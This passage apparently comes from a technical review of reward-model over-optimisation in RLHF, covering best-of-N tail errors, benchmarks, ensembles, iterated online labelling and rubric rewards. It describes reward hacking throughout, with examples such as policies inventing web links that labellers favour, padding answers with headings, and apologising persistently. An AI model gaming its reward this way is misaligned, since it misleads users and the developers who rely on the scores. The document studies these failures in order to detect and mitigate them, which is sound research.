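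The PPE pools are also poorly suited to finding a narrow fault in an otherwise accurate reward model. Their 32 responses per prompt are too few to measure the top 1%, and Frick and colleagues discarded most prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the responses were correct. Suppose that 5% of the responses to a prompt are wrong, and that a fifth of those outscore every correct response while the rest score below all of them. The reward model then ranks 80% of correct-incorrect pairs properly, and a random response is correct 95% of the time. But every response in the top 1% is wrong, so best-of-256 gives a wrong answer 92% of the time. The filter would have removed this prompt. The mathematics pools with 256 responses weren't filtered this way, and their results in the normal format were reassuring, but they cover only one policy.

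### Competition between correct and incorrect answers

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, explain how a reward model can be right on average and wrong at the top. Best-of-N returns a correct answer only if the highest score among the correct answers beats the highest score among the incorrect ones. If the scores in each group are normally distributed, the highest of n scores is roughly

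mean + standard deviation × √(2 ln n)

For small n, the group with the higher mean usually wins. For large n, the group with the wider spread wins, as in the earlier example of error that is wider for bad responses. If correct answers have the higher mean and incorrect ones the larger standard deviation, the two maxima meet at about

n* = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) )

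Suppose correct answers score one point higher on average than incorrect ones, and their scores have a standard deviation of 1. The table covers several standard deviations for the scores of incorrect answers.

| Standard deviation, incorrect answers | Rank accuracy | Crossover n* |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 75% | 5 × 10²¹ |
| 1.3 | 73% | 259 |
| 1.5 | 71% | 7 |

Rank accuracy hardly changes, but the crossover moves from a number too large to ever reach to 7. The formula is only approximate, especially for small n. It ignores the share of answers that are correct, and it gives the point where the two maxima meet rather than the best N. Still, it shows why rank accuracy can be a poor guide to the right N even when it identifies the worst reward models.

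Yano and colleagues then looked for this pattern in real scores. They used six reward models to score 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and language model. Their summary statistics cover three pairings of a mathematics dataset with a language model, or 18 cases across the six reward models. Correct answers had the higher average score in all 18 cases, and incorrect answers had the larger score variance in 16.

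They suggest that reward hacking, by which they mean accuracy that rises and then falls as N grows, may therefore be common in practice. But a large variance can come from either end of the score distribution. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, incorrect answers had a longer tail of low scores than of high scores for all six reward models, and very low scores for wrong answers do no harm.

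The accuracy figures are also less alarming than the variances. For the four reward models with full tables, accuracy over all problems was higher at N = 8,192 than at N = 32. With an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, it rose from 33.5% to 39.5% over all problems but fell from 15.7% to 4.9% on those that Yano and colleagues class as reward hacking. Some of that fall probably comes from how the problems are grouped. At N = 8,192, most draws from a pool of 10,000 include the top-scoring response, so accuracy on a problem depends largely on whether that response is correct. Problems whose accuracy falls are mostly those where the top-scoring response is wrong.

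The average can rise even when more sampling does harm on many prompts. Because prompts differ in this way, a single cap on sampling sacrifices gains on some to prevent losses on others.

### What reward-model benchmarks predict

Developers choosing a reward model usually start with a public benchmark. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is one such benchmark, with 1,865 prompts in six categories. In five categories, the reward model has to pick the right response out of four, so guessing gives 25%. The sixth, Ties, has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. The reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among the right ones. The second condition is relevant to the tail because optimisation selects for errors such as a large, arbitrary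 lead for one of several equally good answers.

Malik and colleagues found that benchmark scores correlate strongly with results under best-of-N, but for PPO they describe the benchmark as only a helpful signal. PPO training could go much worse if the reward model and the policy came from different model lineages, so the reward model with the highest benchmark score was not always the best choice. *RM-Bench* (2024) also reports that higher-scoring reward models give larger gains under best-of-N, based on code and mathematics tasks with a 13-billion-parameter policy.

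Best-of-N is easier to predict, probably because its candidates come from an unoptimised model, as many benchmark responses do, whereas reinforcement learning moves the policy toward responses that no benchmark contains. Choosing among four responses is also a mild test, because even if all four were random draws from one policy, the best would be in the top 1% only 3.9% of the time. In RewardBench 2 they are often not random draws, since the team prompted models to produce flawed answers in several categories.

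PPE tests optimisation more directly. For each reward model, Frick and colleagues plot the correctness of the selected response as the number of candidates rises from 1 to 32, and report both the peak and the final value. A final value below the peak is a sign of over-optimisation. Many reward models over-optimised on MBPP+, though this doesn't independently confirm the audit's result, because Gui and colleagues used the same pools.

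Frick and colleagues also trained language models against selected reward models and had users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous responses, judge the results. Among the top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench were correlated with worse language models after training. This is stronger evidence against relying on benchmark accuracy than the best-of-N data, though it covers only one benchmark and a limited set of reward models.

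They also say that choosing among 32 responses shifts the policy about as far as PPO would, which is doubtful as a general claim. The best-of-N formula gives a KL divergence of 2.5 nats at N = 32, and reinforcement learning moved the policy much further than best-of-N did in the gold-model experiment. A good result with 32 candidates is therefore weak evidence about what would happen in a long training run.

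### What to do about a bad reading

Collecting better tail data takes time. Until then, a developer can limit the damage by selecting less aggressively or by lowering the scores that look least reliable.

The simplest remedy is to cap N. Across all 65 combinations, the audit's caps raised correctness by an average of 0.0085 compared with best-of-32. Nearly all of this came from the six combinations with a negative tail excess, where the average gain was 0.092. Where the best N is 1, the cap means not using the reward model for that task.

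Yano and colleagues propose a way to set a separate sampling cap for each prompt without labels. As scores come in, their method fits two normal distributions to them and treats the one with the higher mean as the scores of correct answers. After at least 32 samples, it stops sampling if the other distribution is wider and the number of samples has passed the estimated crossover n*.

With a planned N of 8,192 and one of the reward models from the RewardBench 2 project, this rule cut sampling by 32% and raised accuracy from 34.3% to 35.0%. With three Skywork models, it cut sampling by 21% to 28% and changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. On the problems classed as reward hacking, the RewardBench 2 model's accuracy fell from 19.0% at N = 32 to 5.7% without the rule and 11.6% with it, so the rule prevented less than half of the loss. The rule also relies on correct answers scoring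 higher on average, which is not true for the four reward models in the audit that ranked most pairs of programs the wrong way round.

Soft selection keeps all the candidates but makes the choice less extreme. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) describes drawing n responses and choosing one at random, with probability proportional to exp(score/λ). With scores of 4, 3 and 0 and λ = 1, the probabilities are 72%, 27% and 1%. With λ = 0.25, the top response has a 98% chance of being chosen. As λ approaches zero, the method becomes ordinary best-of-N. If λ is fixed, the method approaches the ideal policy under a KL penalty as n grows.

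A response with an enormous score will still be chosen almost every time. With λ = 1, a response scoring 20 is nearly nine million times as likely to be chosen as one scoring 4. Gui and colleagues avoid this by using ranks instead of scores, and choose the strength of selection on the calibration half. At a moderate setting, the top response out of 32 has about a 22% chance of being chosen, however large its lead. This gained 0.0068 over all 65 combinations and 0.092 on the six with a bad tail. The cap did about equally well, so the choice between them matters little on this evidence.

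Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, adapt the rule to the shape of each prompt's scores. They rescale scores to lie between 0 and 1 and give each response the weight

[1 + (α − 1) × score/λ]^(1/(α − 1))

where α lies between 1 and 2. Near α = 1 this is soft best-of-N. At α = 2 the weight grows only linearly with the score, which is a cautious rule known as inference-time pessimism. With λ = 0.1, a response that scores 1 gets 148 times the weight of a response that scores 0.5 under the first rule, but only 1.8 times under the second.

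To set α, the method takes the top √N scores for the prompt and uses the Hill estimator to measure how tightly they cluster near the maximum. The tighter the clustering, the closer α is to 2. Hsu and colleagues call tight clustering a heavy tail. This differs from heavy-tailed error, in which a few responses get scores far above all the others.

The tests of Best-of-Tails used mathematics and multiple-choice questions, with N up to 1,024. Under ordinary and soft best-of-N, true reward rose and then fell as N grew. Pessimism prevented the fall but stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails reached a higher peak than pessimism and also avoided the fall. The audit, by contrast, found no supported fall on mathematics in the normal format. The difference may be due to the larger N and weaker reward models in these tests, where one reward model had only 1.4 billion parameters.

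Hsu and colleagues warn that their tail estimate can be noisy when N is below 50. A more basic weakness is that the method uses no true labels, so it can't distinguish a large group of excellent answers from a large group of overrated ones. The poor AUC that Gui and colleagues found for score spread is also a reason for caution, although they used a different statistic and lacked the data to test Best-of-Tails itself.

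Ensembles change the scores instead of the selection rule, so they also work with reinforcement learning. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) trains several reward models and compares three ways of combining their scores: the average, the lowest, and the average minus a penalty proportional to the variance. Suppose four of five reward models give a response a score of 2 and the fifth mistakenly gives it 12, while all five give another response 3. The first response has the higher average, 4 against 3, so averaging would still let the policy exploit the fifth model's error. Using the lowest score ranks the second response higher, 3 against 2. Subtracting 0.1 times the variance also ranks it higher, because this reduces the first response's score to 2.4 and leaves the second's at 3.

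The main result is that ensembles reduce over-optimisation, though Gui and colleagues say this holds only in some regimes. As in the split-data experiment, disagreement reveals only the errors that the models don't share. The penalty can also lower the score of an excellent response because it is unusual. Because every extra model takes memory and computing time, *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) aims to estimate the uncertainty from a single trained reward model.

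### No certificate beyond the pool

A good result applies only up to the size of the pool. Gui and colleagues prove that for any pool size, a reward model can have a curve that looks almost unchanged within the pool but later returns to the average. Suppose that 0.01% of responses are worthless but outscore everything else. A pool of 500 prompts with 256 responses each would contain about 13 of them. They would rank first for about 2.5% of the prompts, close to the standard error of 2.2 points for an estimate at N = 256. At N = 10,000, such responses would be selected 63% of the time. Adding prompts makes this fault easier to detect, but directly measuring what happens at a larger N requires a larger pool for each prompt.

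The evidence is also limited because the audit and the tail-competition study cover only tasks with a correctness check. For open-ended writing, the labels would have to come from people, who often disagree about which of two excellent responses is better.

Auditing is harder for reinforcement learning. By the earlier conversion between KL divergence and rarity, the best of 256 responses corresponds to at most 5.5 nats. Many training runs go well beyond that, to responses too rare to find even in a larger pool from the base policy. The practical alternative is to draw a new pool from the policy during training and repeat the audit as the policy changes.

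## Collecting tail samples from the model being trained

An audit can show that a reward model overrates some of its top-scoring responses, but correcting those scores requires new labels for responses in the upper tail. The model being trained can supply these responses, either through rejection sampling from the base policy or through iterated online RLHF, in which labellers judge the optimised policy's responses in each round.

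### Choosing N and the pairs

*Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2024) describes the usual practice as sampling several responses to a prompt from the initial model and picking two at random. Rejection sampling instead selects responses by proxy score. The developer has to decide how many responses to draw and whether to choose one or both in each pair by score.

A larger N reaches further into the tail, but the extra responses take time to generate. Bai and colleagues mostly used N = 16, and when crowdworkers pointed out that these conversations were slower, the team raised the workers' pay. In a separate test of helpfulness from an earlier stage of the project, workers clearly preferred the top-scoring response as N increased, up to 64.

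How the pairs are built matters as much as N. If each response in a pair is the best of its own set of 16, about 970 of the 44,000 pairs in the earlier example compare two responses from the top 1%. That number falls to about 34 if the best of 16 is paired with a random one of the other 15, and to practically zero if it is paired with the worst of the 16.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, work out what a reward model learns when an error-free judge picks the winner in each pair from N draws. In their simplest version, the rejected response is a separate random draw. With unlimited data, the fitted score of a response at quantile u of true reward is then

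(N − 1) × ln(u) + constant

For N = 16, the score rises by 10.2 points from the median response to one at the 99th percentile, but by only 0.15 points from there to the very best response. The ranking is correct, but scores within the top 1% are so close that a small fitting error would change the order of those responses. If the rejected response is instead the worst of a separate set of N, ln(u) becomes ln(u/(1 − u)), which spreads the top scores far apart. But such data almost never include direct comparisons between two excellent responses, so in practice the gaps between their scores depend on extrapolation.

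Pukdee and colleagues describe the choice of N as a trade-off. A larger N widens the score gaps, which makes the right order easier to learn, but it narrows the range of responses being compared. They recommend a large N when labels are scarce and a small N when labels are cheap. In a test with prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2.

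That comparison counts each pair as one label, however many responses the judge had to consider. Finding the best of N = 16 responses in a knockout tournament takes 15 comparisons. The paper gives the number as about log₂ N, which would be four, but that is the number of rounds. At 15 comparisons each, the 2,048 pairs would need about 30,700 human judgements, nearly four times as many as the 8,192 pairs. A large N saves labelling only if people can pick the best of many responses at a glance, which is realistic for images according to the paper, or if a reward model makes the selection and people only compare the finalists.

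### Weekly rounds at Anthropic

Bai and colleagues proposed iterated online RLHF to fill in the upper tail, since they expected an optimised policy to write high-scoring responses. About once a week for five weeks, they deployed new policies to the crowdworkers, mixed the resulting comparisons with all the earlier ones, and trained a new reward model and new policies instead of continuing from the previous round. The rounds added 22,000 helpfulness comparisons to the 44,000 from the base policy and the 52,000 from rejection sampling.

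The final reward model scored the rejection-sampled responses higher than the base policy's, and those from the weekly rounds higher still. Both new sources put far more responses in the upper tail. This confirms that the method collects high-scoring responses, but it is weak evidence that they are good. The final reward model would probably have scored them highly either way, because it shared much of its training data with the earlier reward models that had selected or shaped them. The team was optimistic that online training would outperform rejection sampling in the long run, because the final reward model's lower accuracy on the newer responses, discussed earlier, suggested that these responses were harder to tell apart.

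Crowdworkers clearly preferred the final online policies to policies trained only on the base and rejection-sampled data. But the online policies also had about 20% more training data. Their training used four optimisation passes over each batch of responses instead of one, and their reward model could process conversations twice as long.

The team therefore compared two reward models, one trained on the 44,000 base comparisons and the other on an equally large mixture, with about 15,000 comparisons from each of the three sources. They then trained a 52-billion-parameter policy against each reward model with the same settings, for helpfulness only. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained against the mixture's reward model.

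In effect, the team replaced about 29,000 ordinary comparisons with comparisons of higher-scoring responses, and the policy improved. The improvement can't be due to the amount of data or the training settings. By the earlier counting method, about 330 of the 15,000 rejection-sampled comparisons would have both responses in the top 1%, compared with about four in the whole base dataset.

But several other things changed along with tail coverage. Each policy trained partly on prompts from its own reward model's dataset, so the two policies trained on different conversations. In the newer data, the assistant's earlier turns also came from better models. The pool of crowdworkers changed during the project, and the team expects that their quality improved, so the newer labels may have been more accurate. The mixture was also more varied, which could help by itself.

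The experiment also can't show whether the weekly rounds were worth the effort, because both kinds of new data went into the same mixture. Separate runs with only rejection-sampled or only online data would have answered this. Bai and colleagues estimated very roughly that their online policies did about as well as best-of-64 sampling, or better.

### Four rounds with simulated labels

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied the design choices in a much smaller setup, which let them repeat runs, in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They used AlpacaFarm, a public set of instructions for simulating this kind of training. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for the labellers, the policy had 410 million parameters, and most of the proxy reward models had 70 million. In each of four rounds, they collected preference pairs from the latest policy's responses to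 1,000 instructions, trained a new reward model, and ran 6,000 steps of PPO. They repeated most configurations with eight random seeds.

They compared three ways of handling old data, each time restarting the policy from its original fine-tuned version. The first used only the newest 1,000 pairs, the second sampled 1,000 pairs from all rounds so far, and the third concatenated the pairs from all rounds. Concatenation gave the highest gold scores, especially between 50 and 200 nats of KL divergence from the original policy. Sampling from all rounds was slightly better than using only the newest pairs.

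Wolf and colleagues attribute concatenation's advantage to its having four times as much data as the other two methods by the fourth round. The extra data could matter a lot at this scale, since the reward models in the gold-model experiment barely beat chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A run with 4,000 pairs from the original policy would have separated the effect of the amount of data from that of the pairs' distribution.

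The runs that used only the newest pairs are more informative about the tail. Their reward models had 1,000 pairs in both the first and fourth rounds, but by the fourth the responses came from an optimised policy. Gold scores collapsed beyond about 200 nats and became negative in the first round, but stayed positive even at high divergence in the fourth. Neither more data nor better labellers can explain this improvement, because the number of pairs was the same and the same gold model supplied every label. This is probably the cleanest evidence that labels on the optimised policy's own responses help, though it comes from very small models.

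Combining reward models from different rounds was less useful. With 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging their scores or their weights did about as well as using the newest model alone. With 160-million-parameter models, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score came close to concatenation by the fourth round.

The choice of where to restart the policy mattered more.

| Starting point for each round | Result over four rounds |
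|---|---|
| original fine-tuned policy | most robust, with the least over-optimisation |
| weights partway between the last round's start and finish | steady improvement on average, but badly over-optimised runs did not recover |
| last round's final policy | over-optimised again in round two, and the average gold score did not exceed zero in rounds three and four |

A policy that continues from the last round keeps the flaws it learned there, and its responses become less varied, which leaves little to optimise. A KL penalty measured from the start of each round doesn't prevent this, because divergence accumulates across rounds. Restarting from the original policy avoids both problems but also discards useful training. Wolf and colleagues suspect that the partway method could catch up if given more rounds or larger reward models.

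Gains became small after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four under every design. One reason may be that each new reward model has labels for the last policy's responses, but training then moves the next policy toward responses that the new reward model overrates. Wolf and colleagues discuss a theorem under which such a loop would converge if a small change in the reward model produced only a small change in the policy's responses, which PPO generally doesn't guarantee.

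They also measured how much the distribution of proxy scores differed from the distribution of gold scores, because averages can hide problems in the tail. The discrepancy grew again at high divergence in every round, fastest in the first. A growing discrepancy is a useful warning sign, but a small one doesn't show that the reward model is accurate. If a reward model reversed a symmetric set of gold scores, its scores would have exactly the right distribution after rescaling, even though it rated the worst responses highest.

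### Retraining after every batch

If each reward model is reliable only near its training data, more frequent retraining should help. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments at Google DeepMind that retrained the reward model much more often than weekly. The experiments used a Gemma policy with 9 billion parameters and up to 200,000 prompts. A separate reward model, based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, simulated human choices.

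The paper compares several training schedules. Offline training collected all the choices from the original policy before training began. Periodic training retrained both the policy and the reward model from scratch after every 25,600 choices, using all the data collected so far. Online training updated both models after every 64 choices, starting from their current weights. Another online version also used estimates of the reward model's uncertainty to decide which responses to compare. The paper reports that shorter periods work better, but that repeated training from scratch takes a lot of computation, which is why the online versions update the existing models.

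With frequent updates, earlier online algorithms improved for a while and then got much worse. Stopping early or lowering the learning rate helped but reduced performance. Asghari and colleagues instead added a small positive number to every training signal, and the collapse did not occur. Training normally pushes the winning response's probability up as hard as it pushes the losing response's down, and the added number makes the upward push slightly stronger.

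Their full algorithm matched offline training on 200,000 choices with fewer than 20,000. This tenfold reduction combines the effects of frequent updates, the extra positive signal and the choice of uncertain pairs, so it doesn't measure the value of fresh data alone. The claimed thousandfold reduction at a million choices is an extrapolation. The simulator that supplied the labels also scored the final policies, so the experiment leaves out the problems caused by labellers' systematic mistakes.

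These policies continued from their latest weights, an approach that worked badly in the AlpacaFarm study. The frequency of new labels may explain the difference. The AlpacaFarm policies trained for thousands of steps against a fixed reward model before new labels arrived, so they had time to over-optimise. A policy that gets new labels after every 64 choices has less time to exploit an error before labellers see the result.

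### Pairs labelled by the reward model itself

Human labels are the main expense in all of these methods. *West-of-N* (Pace, Mallinson et al., 2024) replaces some of them with a reward model's judgements. It draws N responses (usually 64) from the policy and picks the best and worst according to a reward model trained on human comparisons. It then adds this pair to the training data, with the best response marked as the winner, and trains a new reward model on equal parts of human-labelled and generated pairs.

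The table gives results for summaries of Reddit posts. The reward models had 11 billion parameters, and each started with half of the available human comparisons. The last column shows how often the response that the reward model scored highest out of 64 beat a response from the base policy. A separate model trained on held-out human comparisons judged which response was better.

| Pairs added to the human data | Accuracy on human comparisons | Win rate of best-of-64 |
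|---|---|---|
| none | 70.9% | 85.2% |
| two random responses | 70.2% | 85.0% |
| best of N and a random response | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| best and worst of N | 72.5% | 90.4% |

Labelling random pairs did slight harm because the reward model often mislabels close pairs. The best and worst of 64 responses are usually far apart, so the label is more likely to be right. Pace and colleagues report gains similar to or greater than those from adding the other half of the human data. They suspect that the human comparisons helped less because other models had written many of the responses. In the third row, accuracy fell while the selected responses improved, which is another reason not to judge tail data by accuracy on ordinary pairs.

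Repeating the procedure after reinforcement learning further improved the selected responses but reduced the accuracy gains on human comparisons. The benefits were smaller when the original reward model was less accurate.

The paper proves that if the reward model's predicted win probabilities are never wrong by more than ε, the label is right with probability at least 1 − 2ε as N grows. This error limit must also hold for extreme responses, where scarce data makes large errors most likely. In the earlier worked case, the top 1% of responses by proxy score are worthless. A random pair includes one of them about 2% of the time, but the highest-scoring of 64 responses is one of them 47% of the time. The method would then mark it as the winner, and a larger N would make this more common.

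Pace and colleagues looked for this kind of failure and found none up to N = 64. The labels became more accurate as N grew, as judged by GPT-4. So the method probably works well when the reward model is already reliable that far into the tail. But it can't reveal that a top-scoring response is bad, because no person reviews the response.

Methods from 2026 that update the reward model during policy training have a similar limit if they collect no new labels. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) uses the reward model's own scores to sort the policy's responses into good and bad, discards ambiguous ones, and trains the reward model on the two groups. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives the reward model access to the policy's hidden states, so that scores can adapt as the policy changes. It also describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to apologies,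 after which the policy apologised persistently and training collapsed. If that reward model sorted responses by its own scores, as in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, the apologies would probably end up in the good group.

### Choosing which pairs to label

When people label the data, developers can save effort by choosing the most informative pairs to label, which is called active learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists uncertainty, diversity, cost and whether the data come from the current policy among the factors that guide this choice.

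How informative a pair is depends on what we want to learn from its label. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a label on a pair with win probability p carries information p(1 − p) about the gap between the two scores, which is 0.25 for an even match and 0.045 for a gap of three points. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) therefore favours nearly tied pairs.

But two responses can be nearly tied because they are nearly identical, and the reward model learns very little from comparing them. Suppose the score is w times the response's length, where w is unknown but close to 1. If the lengths differ by d and the longer response wins with probability p, a label carries information d² × p(1 − p) about w. This is 0.0025 for d = 0.1, 0.44 for d = 2.4 and 0.17 for d = 5. The best pair therefore has a gap of about 2.4 points, at which the longer response wins 92% of the time. Shen,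 Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, apply this kind of calculation to the final layer of a reward model. They recommend comparing responses with moderate score differences while also covering a wide range of responses.

None of these measures targets the upper tail by itself, since a strange pair of terrible answers can also be very informative, so the pairs have to come from a policy that writes high-scoring responses. *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) repeatedly generates pairs with the latest policy, ranks them by how useful their labels should be, and sends only the top pairs to the labeller. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) uses a running estimate of response quality to choose which pairs to label next, and *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (2024) selects prompts. According to Asghari and colleagues, earlier work on active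 exploration reported savings of two to five times, on a narrower range of prompts than theirs.

### How collection goes wrong

Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's responses more alike, so new pairs contain fewer useful contrasts. The earlier policies, for example, recommended therapy whenever a user was unhappy. If 95% of the responses to such users do this, about 90% of the pairs contain two recommendations of therapy, and only 9.5% compare one with something else. When both responses recommend therapy, labellers can say which is better written, but their choice can't show that the recommendation itself is a mistake.

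Pairing the policy with an older version that recommends therapy half the time would raise that share to 50%. Partly for this reason, Bai and colleagues deployed several snapshots at once, from different rounds and stages of training. To notice the problem early, a developer can track the policy's entropy, which measures how varied its responses are, or check how often both responses in a pair make the same choice.

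Labellers may also be unable to tell excellent responses apart. Suppose they pick the better response 75% of the time on ordinary pairs but 55% of the time in the upper tail. Determining which of two kinds of response is better then takes about 33 times as many labels in the tail. Having several people judge the same pairs would reveal this problem, because their agreement would fall toward chance as the scores rise.

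More labels don't help when labellers make the same mistake. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63% of a sample of ordinary comparisons. Anthropic didn't expect the workers to do much fact-checking, and they often preferred responses with web links that didn't work. A policy that learns to invent links would get good labels for them in every round, and training on those labels would raise the reward model's scores for such responses. The crowdworkers would still agree with each other, so their agreement wouldn't reveal the error, and the developer needs more careful judges to check the labels.

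A flawed reward model also affects which responses labellers see. Rejection sampling is likely to show them a response that the model overrates, which they can mark down, but they may never see an excellent kind of answer that it underrates. In best-of-16 sampling, a response with a median proxy score is about 2,000 times less likely to be selected than in a single draw. The next reward model gets almost no new data about such answers and can easily repeat the error.

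Developers can guard against this by including some random draws in every round. If labellers often prefer a random draw to the top-scoring response, the reward model is missing something they value. Random draws reduce tail coverage somewhat, and they help only while the policy still produces the underrated answers. After several rounds of reinforcement learning, the policy may have stopped producing them, and comparisons from earlier rounds may then be the only evidence that labellers liked such answers.

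## Collecting tail samples from stronger models and by adversarial search

The policy may never write some kinds of excellent answer, so sampling from it can't supply them. A stronger model can write them on request, and so can a person or model that rewrites the policy's drafts. These responses are off-policy data, meaning they come from something other than the model being trained. They are good and fairly cheap to collect, but a reward model trained on them may learn to reward the source's style instead of quality.

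The opposite kind of tail sample is a poor response that the reward model scores highly. Developers have to find these responses, but they don't need a stronger model to write them.

### Learning the source instead of the quality

Suppose each preference pair sets a stronger model's response against one from the base policy, and the stronger model's response wins 95% of the time. A reward model that detects only the stronger model's habits, such as section headings and a closing summary, can predict 95% of the labels. Maximum likelihood training scores responses with those habits ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.9 points, higher. This alone lowers the loss from 0.693 to 0.199, so learning real quality can reduce it little further. A policy trained against these scores could gain most of the 2.9 points by adding headings and summaries to the same mediocre answers.

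Drawing both responses in a pair from the same source removes this shortcut. *Chasing the Tail* tested such pairs on 5,000 medical questions. The base policy, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B-Base, wrote one set of pairs, Google's much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote another, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 labelled both. The researchers trained one reward model on each set and a third on both together, then optimised the base policy against each reward model. GPT-4.1 compared the optimised policies' responses with those of Qwen3-8B, a more capable relative of the base policy. The researchers also evaluated the policies on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with expert-written criteria.

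| Training pairs | Win rate against Qwen3-8B | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| on-policy | 26.8% | 0.304 |
| off-policy | 22.4% | 0.280 |
| both | 30.7% | 0.303 |

Adding the off-policy responses raised the win rate by 3.9 percentage points and left the HealthBench score unchanged, although the paper's discussion says they did not help. With 1,000 test questions, the standard error of the difference between two such win rates is about 2 points, so the gain could be partly luck. It could also come from having twice as many pairs, and there was no run with 10,000 on-policy pairs to test this.

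According to the paper, the off-policy pairs taught the reward model superficial features that appeal to a judge like GPT-4.1. They can't have taught it a general preference for Gemini's style, because Gemini wrote both responses in each pair. A simpler explanation for the poor result of off-policy data alone is that the differences between two Gemini answers are not the same kind as those between two answers from a weak policy. Learning to pick the better explained of two correct diagnoses may not help much in spotting a wrong one. The reward models also had plenty of opportunity to overfit, because they trained for ten passes over the data, whereas Bai and colleagues typically made one.

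### What larger datasets add

*Chasing the Tail* notes that other teams have trained good Bradley-Terry reward models on off-policy data, using up to 20 million high-quality samples. It cites a project by the company Skywork AI, whose results only partly support this.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and trained their main reward models on a curated subset of 26 million. These pairs are off-policy for almost any model a developer would want to train, but the resulting reward models still worked well in reinforcement learning. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters averaged 33.2 on four benchmarks after supervised fine-tuning. Training it against the team's earlier 8-billion-parameter reward model lowered the average to 31.6, while training it against the new one of the same size raised the average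 to 40.9.

On an early version of the data, adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the starting set brought almost no improvement on reward-model benchmarks. But an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on only about 290,000 curated pairs beat the best earlier open one, which had 70 billion parameters.

People first compared pairs of responses, and they checked facts with search engines and had code run before choosing the better one. Language models then labelled similar pairs, using the human labels as examples. After eight rounds, reward models trained on these labels checked the remaining tens of millions of pairs, and language models judged only some of the pairs where the existing label looked wrong. The average benchmark score rose from 73.0 to 83.0 over the eight rounds, compared with a rise from 70.5 to 74.5 when language models did the same work without human guidance. The team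 produced 2,000 to 3,000 human annotations a week for about nine months, or roughly 100,000 in total.

So off-policy data can train a good reward model, but careful labelling matters more than having tens of millions of pairs. Specialised fields may not have even 290,000 pairs, the size of the curated set, which is 58 times the 5,000 used in the medical test. Liu and colleagues did not measure how many of their pairs lay in any policy's upper tail, so the gains may come from better labels on ordinary responses.

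### Refining a rubric

*Chasing the Tail* proposes another way to use excellent responses when there are few of them. Instead of training a network on the responses, a language model compares them and writes down what makes one better. The result is a rubric reward, a score computed from a written list of weighted criteria that a judge model checks one by one. If criterion i has weight wᵢ, and vᵢ is 1 when the response meets it and 0 otherwise, then

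score = Σ wᵢvᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The style of the exemplars can't affect this score unless a criterion mentions it or the judge makes a mistake. The score also can't exceed 1, so no response can get the unbounded lead that a single comparison can produce under the Bradley-Terry loss.

The drawback is that good responses often tie. The experiments trained the policy with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which draws several responses to a prompt (16 in this case) and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all 16 meet the same criteria, the policy learns nothing about which was best. The refinement procedure is meant to break such ties:

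1. Ask a language model, called the proposer, to write a rubric from the prompt alone, with a weight from 1 to 3 for each criterion.
2. Score all the candidate responses with the current rubric.
3. Take the two with the highest scores.
4. Ask the proposer what separates them.
5. Add the difference as a new criterion, or rewrite an existing one, and go back to step 2.

Each round therefore focuses on the responses that the current rubric rates highest. One of the paper's examples is a question about a young girl with repeated pain at the inner corner of the eye who now has chills, double vision and a swollen optic nerve. The likely diagnosis is cavernous sinus thrombosis, a dangerous blood clot behind the eyes. Two responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro gave this diagnosis, called it an emergency and explained the symptoms, and each scored 18 out of 20.

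Only the first response called for urgent imaging, such as a contrast CT or MRI scan, to confirm the diagnosis, so the proposer made this a criterion with a weight of 2. It also added a criterion, with a weight of 1, about other nerves that the clot might affect. The judge marked both criteria as met only by the first response. Under the refined rubric, the responses scored 25 and 22 out of 27. A doctor could defend the imaging criterion on medical grounds, and a policy that learned to meet it would give safer advice.

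### Results with refined rubrics

The experiments used GPT-4.1 as the proposer and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini to check the criteria. To vary candidate quality, the researchers took "good" responses from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and "great" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the diverse version, they drew 16 responses per prompt from a wider set of leading models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. The win rates below are again against Qwen3-8B.

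| Rubric | Health win rate | HealthBench | Finance win rate | Accuracy, high-reward pairs | Accuracy, low-reward pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| prompt only | 21.7% | 0.300 | 37.2% | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| one good pair | 22.4% | 0.291 | 39.1% | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| one great pair | 26.5% | 0.316 | 42.2% | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| four great pairs | 31.4% | 0.335 | 48.9% | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| four great and diverse pairs | 34.4% | 0.351 | 49.6% | 47.9% | 69.8% |

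In health, the untrained base policy won 10.8% of its comparisons, and even the prompt-only rubric doubled that rate. Refinement with four great and diverse pairs added another 12.7 points, more than six standard errors. Great responses helped more than good ones in every column except accuracy on low-reward pairs.

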